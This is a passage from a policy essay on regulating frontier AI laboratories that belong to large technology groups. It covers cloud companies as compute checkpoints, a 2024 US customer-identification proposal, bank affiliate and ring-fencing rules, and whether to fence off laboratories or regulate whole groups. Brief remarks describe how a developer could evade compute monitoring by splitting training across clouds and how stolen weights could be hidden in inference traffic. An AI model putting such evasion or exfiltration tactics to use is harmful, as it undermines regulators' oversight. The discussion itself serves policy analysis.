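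Small laboratories may have trouble getting these terms from a company the size of Amazon. Banks have had the same complaint, and the 2019 guidelines let several banks share one audit of a common supplier. AI developers could do the same. Inside a group, the terms are hard to enforce because a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its sister company over a late notice. The state should therefore be able to fine the supplier directly for breaking the rules on notice and inspection, whether or not it belongs to the developer's group.

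### Cloud companies as checkpoints

A law could go further and have cloud companies help police developers. Heim and colleagues compare this with the way governments use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. They propose that companies that supply computing secure the models, keep records of who uses how much, check that customers' claims are true, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Regulators now rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, and they could check those reports against a cloud company's records.

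A cloud company can use its billing data to estimate how much computing a customer has done, without reading any of the customer's files. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The customer can't have performed more than 3.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the chips averaged 34% of their peak speed, the total was about 1.1 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. (Heim and colleagues put the number of chips needed at around 60,000 on similar assumptions, which seems too high.)

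It is harder to tell what the chips were doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with distinctive traffic between them and little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software on such signals to identify which of ten types of model a job used, with 95% accuracy. That may not be accurate enough, because a cloud company checking 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50, and some of those customers might be investigated without cause. The research also used fairly standardised jobs that nobody was trying to hide.

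A developer could hide the size of its training by splitting it between two cloud companies, so that neither saw more than half. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, and letting cloud companies share some information with each other.

Cloud companies can't yet check the things that matter most for safety, such as which tests a developer ran and what the results were. Some modern chips have a sealed area where a program can run and produce a certificate of what it did, without revealing anything else to the machine's owner. A developer might one day use this to prove that its model passed a particular test, but in 2024 the technique was still unproven for this purpose.

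Heim and colleagues want these rules to cover groups that supply their own computing, because otherwise Google or Meta could avoid the rules by claiming to have no customer.

### The American customer-identification proposal

The US government proposed a limited version in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep them for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

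The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, would also have required cloud companies to report within 15 days any deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with abilities useful for hacking. The government would have defined such models in later technical rules.

The rule did not apply to customers whose owners were all American. Amazon would have had to report a training run by the French company Mistral if the model was large enough, but not an identical one by an American start-up. The rule depended on nationality rather than group ownership, and its definitions made no exception for affiliates, so an American cloud company might have had to report a model it trained for its own British subsidiary.

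The proposal also covered investors. In one example, an American company buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model of the kind the proposal covers. The drafters evidently saw no reason to exempt a cloud company that was also an investor, but they added no check on whether it would report honestly about a company in which it had just invested.

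The government has never finalized the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* records no step after the public consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal. The part on AI training lost much of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still revive them.

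Industry disliked the proposal. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked the government to reconsider it. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal would divert money and attention from real security work. ITIF also doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American networks with valid accounts.

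This is a good objection to checking everyone who rents a server, but a weaker one to checking those who train frontier models. A hacker can use a stolen account to hide their identity for an afternoon, but nobody can rent 40,000 chips for three months that way. So few customers rent at that scale that checking them would cost very little.

### When the cloud company has a stake in the result

A checkpoint is useful only if the company that runs it reports honestly. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and a developer have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports if they are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from fast progress. They give Google as an example of a single firm in both roles, and Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic as examples of close partners.

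If the cloud company owns the developer, the cloud company's report adds little to the developer's own, because the parent can decide what both tell the regulator. Even under the same reporting rule, the regulator would get two separate accounts of an independent developer's training but in effect only one of a subsidiary's.

A cloud company that only funds a developer has a milder form of the same conflict, because it would lose money on its shares in the developer if a regulator stopped a training run. Even a supplier that owns no shares might hesitate to report a customer as large as OpenAI is for Microsoft.

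However, giving cloud companies safety powers over the developers they host could harm competition. A cloud company that also makes its own models might report a rival over trivial matters or use those powers to learn what the rival is doing. FTC staff found that cloud partners already see a good deal of sensitive information about developers. Letting a cloud company cut off computing would be even more dangerous, since it could delay a rival's model and call it a safety measure.

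Amazon is a rival, an investor and a reseller, so a regulator couldn't assume that its reports erred in any one direction.

Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and perhaps licences for the cloud companies themselves. In the longer term they would also consider rules to keep cloud companies and developers sufficiently independent of each other, including limits on partnerships under competition law. (The next section deals with separating a developer from its own group.)

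Another proposal is a public register of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would let a regulator compare a cloud company's reports with the number of chips it owns. This would work well for chips the company buys from Nvidia. But Google designs many of its own chips and uses a large share of them itself, so it might never sell or transfer them. The register would also have to include chips a company has made for its own use.

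Some simpler safeguards would help too. Cloud companies could report facts that require little judgement, such as the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates, and let the regulator decide whether anything was wrong. The staff who write the reports could work separately from the cloud company's own AI laboratory and sales department. The customer, who may be a rival, could receive a copy and dispute any false accusation. Where the customer is the cloud company's own laboratory, the regulator should read the usage meters itself or send an independent auditor. Except in an emergency, a cloud company should cut off a developer on safety grounds only when the regulator orders it to, and the developer should have a quick right of appeal.

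## Should the developer be fenced off, or the whole group regulated?

A legislature that worries about AI laboratories inside large groups can keep the laboratory apart from the rest of the group, or it can put duties on the group as a whole. Financial regulators already face this choice, because large technology companies also sell payments, loans and insurance. Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute that Restoy co-wrote, set out three options:

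- *Restriction* forbids the combination. American law, for example, stops deposit-taking banks from running significant commercial businesses.
- *Segregation* lets one group own both businesses, but puts the regulated one in a separate company and limits its dealings with the rest.
- *Inclusion* leaves the group as it is and puts duties on the parent because of one activity within the group.

For Google, restriction would make Alphabet sell its AI laboratory. Segregation would let Alphabet keep the laboratory, but separate from the rest of the group. Inclusion would make Alphabet itself responsible for how every part of the group handles the models.

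Ehrentraud and colleagues quickly set restriction aside as too intrusive, since it would deprive the public of some useful technology and leave fewer companies offering financial services. They consider segregation simpler than inclusion and perhaps easier to supervise, but they worry that internal walls may fail under stress, as happened at two financial groups that collapsed in the 1990s. They also note that technology companies do well in finance because they use the same data and computer systems across all their businesses. If the law forbids that sharing, the companies may have no reason to stay in finance, and segregation would then have the same effect as restriction.

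AI laboratories also gain from shared systems. Google trains Gemini on its own chips and offers it through its own search engine. But Anthropic and OpenAI survive as frontier developers without a parent company, so segregation probably wouldn't drive large groups out of AI. It would make an affiliated developer more like a dependent one.

### How the law keeps banks apart from their affiliates

Suppose a bank belongs to the same group as a struggling property company. The group could make the bank lend to the property company, and if the loan went bad, the bank would bear the loss, perhaps along with the public fund that insures its deposits. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act exist largely to prevent this. According to the Federal Reserve, they are also meant to stop a bank from passing its subsidy from the public safety net on to its affiliates.

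Section 23A limits the amount of a bank's "covered transactions" with its affiliates, including loans to an affiliate and purchases of its assets. Under the U.S. Code's *Banking affiliates*, these transactions with any one affiliate can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital stock and surplus, which is roughly the owners' money in the bank. The Federal Reserve gives the limit for all affiliates together as 20%.

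A bank with $50 billion in capital could therefore lend the property company up to $5 billion. If it lent $4 billion to each of three affiliates, every loan would meet the 10% limit, but the total of $12 billion would exceed the 20% limit of $10 billion. A bank that obeys the limits can lose at most a fifth of its capital this way, even if all its affiliates collapse at once. It should lose much less, because each affiliate must put up collateral worth at least as much as its loan, as OpenJurist's *12 USC 371c* shows.

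Section 23B requires a bank to deal with its affiliates on market terms or, where no market exists, on terms at least as good for the bank as those it would offer an outsider. This covers services as well as loans, so a bank can't overpay a sister company for running its computers. The Federal Reserve (2002) turned both sections into a detailed rule called Regulation W.

Britain goes further with ring-fencing. Since 2019 its largest banks have had to keep deposits, ordinary loans and other services for households and small businesses in a separate company from their riskier trading and investment business. The ring-fenced bank has its own board and treats the rest of its group largely as outsiders.

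People disagree about whether the protection justifies its drawbacks. Penn argues in *UK Ring-fencing Reform* (2026) that later rules on capital and on winding up failed banks have largely achieved the aims of ring-fencing, and that ring-fencing draws investment away from the rest of the economy. He is a partner in a law firm that works for large institutions, some of which would presumably benefit from looser rules. But an independent panel led by Keith Skeoch, a former fund-management executive, also concluded in 2022 that the benefits would shrink as the other rules became established.

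The government has decided to keep ring-fencing but relax it. HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* announced in May 2026 that banks would get a "growth allowance", which could free up to £80 billion for British firms. That figure is a forecast of what banks might lend, not a measure of what ring-fencing has cost. Mondaq's *Mansion House 2026 Speech* (2026) explains that a ring-fenced bank could do business the regime otherwise prohibits, up to 10% of its credit-risk-weighted assets (its loans and similar claims, with riskier ones counting for more). LBC's *Treasury launches reforms to ease ring-fencing rules on banks* reports that the banking regulator also plans to relax the rules on services shared between the ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group, to cut compliance costs.

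No large ring-fenced bank has failed, so nobody knows whether ring-fencing would work in a crisis. In March 2023 HSBC's ring-fenced bank rescued the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, and the government exempted the rescued bank from some ring-fencing rules to make the deal work. The exemption may well have been sensible, but this one small case suggests that governments will bend such rules in an emergency.

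### General Electric's finance arm

An AI laboratory inside a large technology group looks more like GE Capital than a high-street bank. GE Capital was a finance company owned by General Electric, which made jet engines and medical scanners, and it had $482 billion in assets in 2015. A council of American regulators had decided that its failure could endanger the financial system, which put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

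The Federal Reserve's *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards and Reporting Requirements to General Electric Capital* (2015) set rules for this one company. From January 2018, a majority of GE Capital's directors would have to be independent of the management of both GE and GE Capital. An independent director would chair the board, and only independent directors could sit on its risk committee. GE Capital would also have to deal with the rest of GE on market terms, as a bank must under section 23B, and show each year that it could afford its payments to its parent.

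Two arguments over the draft order are relevant to AI. The first was about GE Capital's board, where the Federal Reserve initially wanted at least two directors who did not sit on GE's board. GE's independent directors objected that this would put the two in an impossible position. Under Delaware law, the directors of a wholly owned company owe their loyalty to its owner, but the order would expect these two to focus on the risks to GE Capital. The Federal Reserve dropped the requirement but kept the right to revisit it.

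GE Capital also asked the Federal Reserve to exempt its existing deals with GE, because changing them would be expensive. The Federal Reserve replied that bringing a deal up to market terms costs something only if GE had been getting better terms than an outsider would. In that case, GE Capital had been subsidising its parent, which the rule was meant to stop.

None of these rules took effect. GE had already announced that it would sell most of GE Capital, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council withdrew GE Capital's designation on 28 June 2016. The order then lapsed automatically, a year and a half before the rules on the board and on market terms were due to start. By the time of the withdrawal, GE Capital had disposed of about $272 billion in assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

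In *FSOC’s De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for strict financial regulation, calls this proof that the law works as designed. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, describes GE's path as "radical surgery" and warns against drawing firm conclusions from one unusual company. That warning seems right, because GE may have had other reasons to shrink its finance business.

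Even on the favourable reading, the result might not apply to AI. A smaller lender does less damage if it fails, but if a technology group responds to strict rules by selling its laboratory, the buyer gets an equally capable model.

### Why a cap on loans has no good equivalent for AI

Section 23A works because limiting how much a bank lends an affiliate also limits how much it can lose. A bank that has lent an affiliate 10% of its capital can lose the whole loan and carry on. A similar limit wouldn't work for model weights, because a single copy is as useful to a thief as the original. A law that let a laboratory share 10% of its weights with each sister company would be pointless, because a tenth of a model is useless and ten companies could put the pieces together.

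The nearest equivalent is probably a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte. If only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief needs 100 days to take it all, and someone may notice. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in 2025.

The limit is much weaker for a popular model. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a model that gives a billion such answers a day sends out about 6 terabytes. A skilled thief could hide several copies of the whole file in that traffic. The limit would therefore work better before release than after.

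Bank rules also differ because they mostly protect depositors' money inside the fence from risks outside it, such as a property company that wants a loan. An AI laboratory may need protection from its group too, for instance from a parent that wants to release a model early, but much of the danger comes from the model itself, which is inside the fence. Rules for AI laboratories therefore have to control who can get in, what can get out, and which staff can do either.

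Mistakes are also harder to correct than in banking. An insurance fund can repay depositors, but nobody can recall model weights that a thief has copied. An AI regulator therefore has to worry about even the first copy, while a bank regulator can tolerate frequent small losses between affiliates.

The rules on boards and market terms don't depend on amounts, so they transfer more easily, as does much of the 2022 paper by Ehrentraud and colleagues. They say most of the risks from technology groups have little to do with whether the group is financially sound, and they don't want capital requirements for most of these groups. They worry more about businesses that rely on the same systems. In late 2021, for example, local faults at Meta and at Amazon's cloud business affected their services worldwide. A fault or a stolen password in a system that an AI laboratory shares with its sister companies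 could spread in much the same way.

### What would a fenced-off laboratory look like?

Suppose a legislature adapted the bank rules for every group that trains a frontier model. The law might require the following:

1. The laboratory is a separate company, and most of its directors are independent of the parent's management.
2. Only the laboratory's staff control access to the weights. Sister companies send requests to the model, as outside customers do, and never receive a copy.
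3. The laboratory buys computing from its group on the terms that an unrelated developer would get.
4. Nobody works for the laboratory and a sister company at the same time, and personal data passes between them only under a written agreement.

This would settle some awkward questions. Waymo would clearly be a third party when it used an unreleased Gemini model, so Google's laboratory would have to publish a report. Fewer people could access the model's weights, and a regulator would know which company to contact. But each of the four rules would also cause problems.

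GE's directors identified the main problem. If the laboratory were a Delaware company wholly owned by Alphabet, its directors would owe their loyalty to Alphabet, however independent they were of Alphabet's managers. The legislature would have to give them a duty to the public that took priority when the two conflicted. Alphabet could still replace them, but the law could at least require it to tell the regulator whenever it removed a director, and why, so that a dismissal straight after a delayed release would look bad.

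The laboratory could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys. But ordinary chips need the decrypted weights in memory to run the model, and the chips belong to the cloud company. Its engineers might still be able to read the weights unless the chips had the sealed areas described earlier. A model that runs on a phone also has to be stored there, so the law would need an exception for small models, which are usually well below the threshold anyway.

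Strictly fencing off the developer could make theft easier. Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the world, and a laboratory that had to hire its own team would probably have a worse one. The British plan to relax the rules on shared services suggests that banks have a similar problem, although the complaint there is about cost. An AI law should let the laboratory use the group's security staff, as long as the laboratory decides what those staff can open and keeps a record of it.

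Section 23B stops a bank from overpaying its affiliates. An AI laboratory is more likely to underpay its parent for computing, since the parent wants it to succeed, and cheap chips don't make its models more dangerous. A rule requiring market prices would mainly help competitors, though it would also help regulators apply laws that cover developers according to their spending on computing. For Google, a regulator could use the price it charges Anthropic for chip capacity as a comparison, but a group that uses all its data centres itself has no such price.

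For safety, the other contract terms matter more than the price. An independent developer might insist that the cloud company report break-ins promptly and charge no penalty if the developer pauses a training run. Under a market-terms rule, the affiliated laboratory could demand the same terms. But if independent developers haven't obtained good terms, the rule would only give the laboratory equally bad ones.

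**Staff and data.** Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023 to make faster progress. A strict fence would instead separate the people who develop models from those who turn them into products. It would also keep some useful information from the laboratory, such as a warning from the group's email staff that a criminal gang was using AI to write fraudulent messages. The limits on data would therefore need a broad exception for safety, which a group could abuse.

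The warning about stress also applies here. If a rival released a much better model, the parent would want its best engineers working on the problem, whichever company employed them. The fence would therefore be weakest when the laboratory was under the most pressure to hurry.

The rule on weights looks the most worthwhile of the four. It addresses a danger specific to AI, and a group could follow it and still keep most of what it gains from owning a laboratory. The staff rule has much greater drawbacks and a less certain benefit.

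### Should cloud companies own AI laboratories at all?

Some competition experts favor the option Ehrentraud and colleagues rejected. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe the industry as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and the products people use. They find the market highly concentrated within several layers and across them, and their proposed remedies include barring companies in one layer from operating in another. American law imposed a similar restriction on railways in 1906, when it forbade them to carry most goods they had produced themselves.

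The case is strongest for cloud computing. In a written statement to the US Senate, Sitaraman said that three companies dominate the cloud market. Ramzanali (2026), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. All three also develop AI models.

The argument for separation goes roughly as follows:

1. Most developers need computing from one of a few cloud companies.
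2. A cloud company with its own model profits if rival developers do badly.
3. It can hold them back in ways that are hard to detect, for example by giving them new chips a few months late.
4. Rules against such conduct are therefore hard to enforce, while separate ownership removes the motive.

The remedy has several versions. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models), or making large technology groups sell their cloud businesses. It also suggests stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes regulating the cloud like a public utility. Its list of tools starts with structural separation, then neutrality requirements, which make a utility serve all customers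 on fair terms.

Separating AI laboratories from cloud companies would clearly help safety in one way, because a cloud company that owned no laboratory would check AI developers more honestly. It might still go easy on its largest customers.

The market for models may, however, be less closed than the argument assumes. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat American models with a fraction of the resources. If that can happen regularly, control of the largest data centres gives less power over who can compete. But DeepSeek's success doesn't make the cloud market less concentrated, and the company still needed a supply of chips.

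Defenders of integrated groups can also argue that separation might leave fewer strong developers. Google is one of the few companies at the frontier, partly because it designs chips and models together. If Alphabet sold the laboratory, the new company would probably rent the same chips from Google and be about as dependent as Anthropic is. A separation rule that also banned large groups from investing in developers would be harder on the independent ones, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have paid for much of their growth.

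Promoting competition can also conflict with safety. If separation gave each developer a fairer chance at the market, it might intensify the race that makes developers hurry. The proposals are a serious answer to the concentration of economic power, which is their main purpose, but breaking up several of the world's largest companies seems a very roundabout way to make frontier models safer.

### Making the parent responsible

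Inclusion relies on the parent's power to give orders to the rest of the group. Under the scheme in Ehrentraud and colleagues, a technology group with a large financial business would get its own legal category, and nearly all the new duties would fall on the parent. The parent would have to record which financial businesses rely on services from which other parts of the group, and work out how badly each would suffer if those services stopped. It would also have to document how data moves between them and test what happens when systems fail. If the supervisor wasn't satisfied with the parent's information about an important service, it could go directly to the unit providing that service.

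Ehrentraud and colleagues see no need to supervise the other commercial units directly, except those that provide critical technology to financial firms. They fear that wider supervision would add complexity and possibly moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they think somebody else is protecting them.

An AI version could have four main duties.

The parent would appoint a responsible officer, who could stop a release or cut off access to a model anywhere in the group. The officer couldn't also run a business that sells the model. If something went wrong, the group could no longer claim that each unit had thought another was in charge.

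The officer would keep a register of the services the laboratory gets from the group and of everyone in the group who has its models. The register might show that the cloud business stores two complete copies of the weights, that the central security team can reset the laboratory's passwords, and that the driverless-car company is using an unreleased model. The regulator could then see that a theft might begin in any of these places.

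Every unit in the group would have to report incidents. If a guard at the data centre suspected a theft, the guard's company would have to tell the officer within 24 hours. The officer would have to tell the state within 72 hours of the guard's discovery, even if the laboratory didn't know yet.

Finally, examiners could investigate a model's use in any company in the group. They could read the cloud company's access records and question the driverless-car company's engineers. The law should limit examiners to people and records connected with frontier models, because an AI safety regulator has no reason to read Alphabet's advertising contracts.

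Regulating the whole group would disrupt it much less than fencing off the developer, because the group could still share staff, chips and security. But the regulator's job would be much harder. Examiners would have to understand how a laboratory, a cloud service and a search engine fit together, which takes more expertise than checking that the developer is still separate. The group's own staff will always know more than the examiners, and a register can easily become a long document that nobody reads.

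Regulating a whole group is also harder when it spans several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent in California, so an American examiner might need British permission to inspect the laboratory. Ehrentraud and colleagues would put the parent's home country in charge of the group-wide rules, while regulators elsewhere shared information and enforced their own laws. If countries couldn't agree, the researchers would accept regional rules as a second-best option. But these rules would have to limit how the regional business shares data and systems with the rest of the group, which would bring back a good deal of segregation.

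There is little evidence for inclusion. The paper offers a design but no results. The most similar rules are those for financial conglomerates, groups that combine businesses such as banking and insurance. The European Union's rules don't cover the parts of a wider group outside the conglomerate. China's rules for financial holding companies deal with shared data and systems, but only among the financial businesses. Neither set of rules shows what happens when a regulator tries to supervise everything a technology group does with one product.

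### When AI is a small part of the business

Ehrentraud and colleagues warn that inclusion could be too burdensome if finance is only a small part of what the group does. They would therefore apply it only above certain thresholds, such as 20% of the group's assets or revenue, or $5 billion in assets. Passing any one of them would be enough, since groups can arrange their accounts to stay below a single threshold.

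A percentage threshold would work badly for AI. Firm A, the invented laboratory from earlier sections, has trained a frontier model, yet its $20 million in revenue is less than a hundredth of one per cent of its group's $300 billion. Lending's share of a group's business is a reasonable sign of how much harm that lending could do, but an AI developer's share is almost no guide to what its model could do if somebody stole it. A law for AI should keep a threshold based on the model or on the developer's spending, and reduce the burden in some other way.

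It could do so by limiting which units have duties. Suppose an industrial group has 150 subsidiaries, one of which has trained a frontier model, and it costs $100,000 a year for a subsidiary to keep its part of the register and train its staff to report incidents. If all 150 have to do this, the group pays $15 million a year. If the duties apply only to the six subsidiaries that hold the weights, use unreleased models or can change the safeguards, it pays $600,000. The other 144 would have no duties, even if they use the released chatbot every day, as thousands of unrelated companies do.

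This would also encourage some voluntary segregation. Each unit with access to the weights would cost the group a little more, so managers would have a reason to ask whether the unit needed that access. The incentive is small for a company like Alphabet, but it favors the right behavior.

The main weakness is that a group could give an unreleased model to all 150 subsidiaries in one afternoon. The law should therefore require the group to add each subsidiary to the register before that subsidiary gets access, rather than at the end of the year.

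### What would an independent developer have to do?

Both options are of little use for comparing the two kinds of developer until it is clear what an independent developer would have to do instead. An independent developer has no parent company to be fenced off from, but it may have a supplier that owns shares in it, knows its plans and stores its weights. The table gives a rough equivalent for each duty.

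| Matter | Segregation: laboratory in a group | Segregation: independent developer | Inclusion: laboratory in a group | Inclusion: independent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on safety | A board mostly independent of the parent's managers | A board mostly independent of its large suppliers and investors | A responsible officer at the parent | A responsible officer at the developer |
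| Weights | Sister companies get no copy | Investors and resellers get no copy | The register lists every unit with a copy | The register lists every outside company with a copy |
| Computing | Market terms from the group | Market terms from any supplier that owns shares | The register shows who can switch it off | The same |
| Incidents | Sister companies must tell the laboratory | Suppliers must tell the developer | Any unit reports through the parent | Suppliers report through the developer |
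| Inspection | The laboratory and its contracts with the group | The developer and its contracts with investors | Any unit that handles the models | The developer, and its suppliers' records about the models |

Applying equivalent segregation rules to independent developers would change some real partnerships, such as one in which FTC staff found engineers from one company working inside the other. If the law banned this between Google and its laboratory, it would be odd to allow it between a cloud company and a laboratory in which it had invested billions.

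Segregation also has a deeper problem, which is that it is hard to apply equally. One of its aims is to protect the people who test models from pressure from the people who sell products, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ both. If Google had to keep its laboratory apart from the team that runs its search engine, equal treatment would seem to require OpenAI to keep its researchers apart from the team that runs ChatGPT. Hardly anybody proposes that, and it would make it harder for researchers to learn how people misuse the model. But without it, the law would give Google's safety staff a protection from commercial pressure that OpenAI's lacked.

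Regulating the whole group is easier to apply evenly than fencing off the developer. The law could put its duties on "the developer and any company that controls it", which would include Alphabet in Google DeepMind's case but only the company itself in the case of a small laboratory with no parent. The small laboratory's officer might be one of its founders, and its register might be only a page long. The wording would also cover the OpenAI Foundation, which seems right because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

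The wording would miss suppliers that don't control the developer. SpaceX, for example, owns xAI and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Under inclusion, SpaceX would have to report the theft of xAI's weights from any of its buildings. If Anthropic kept weights in the same building and the thief took those too, SpaceX would not have to report that theft unless the law also covered suppliers. The simplest solution is to make a group report the theft of any frontier model it holds, whoever developed it.
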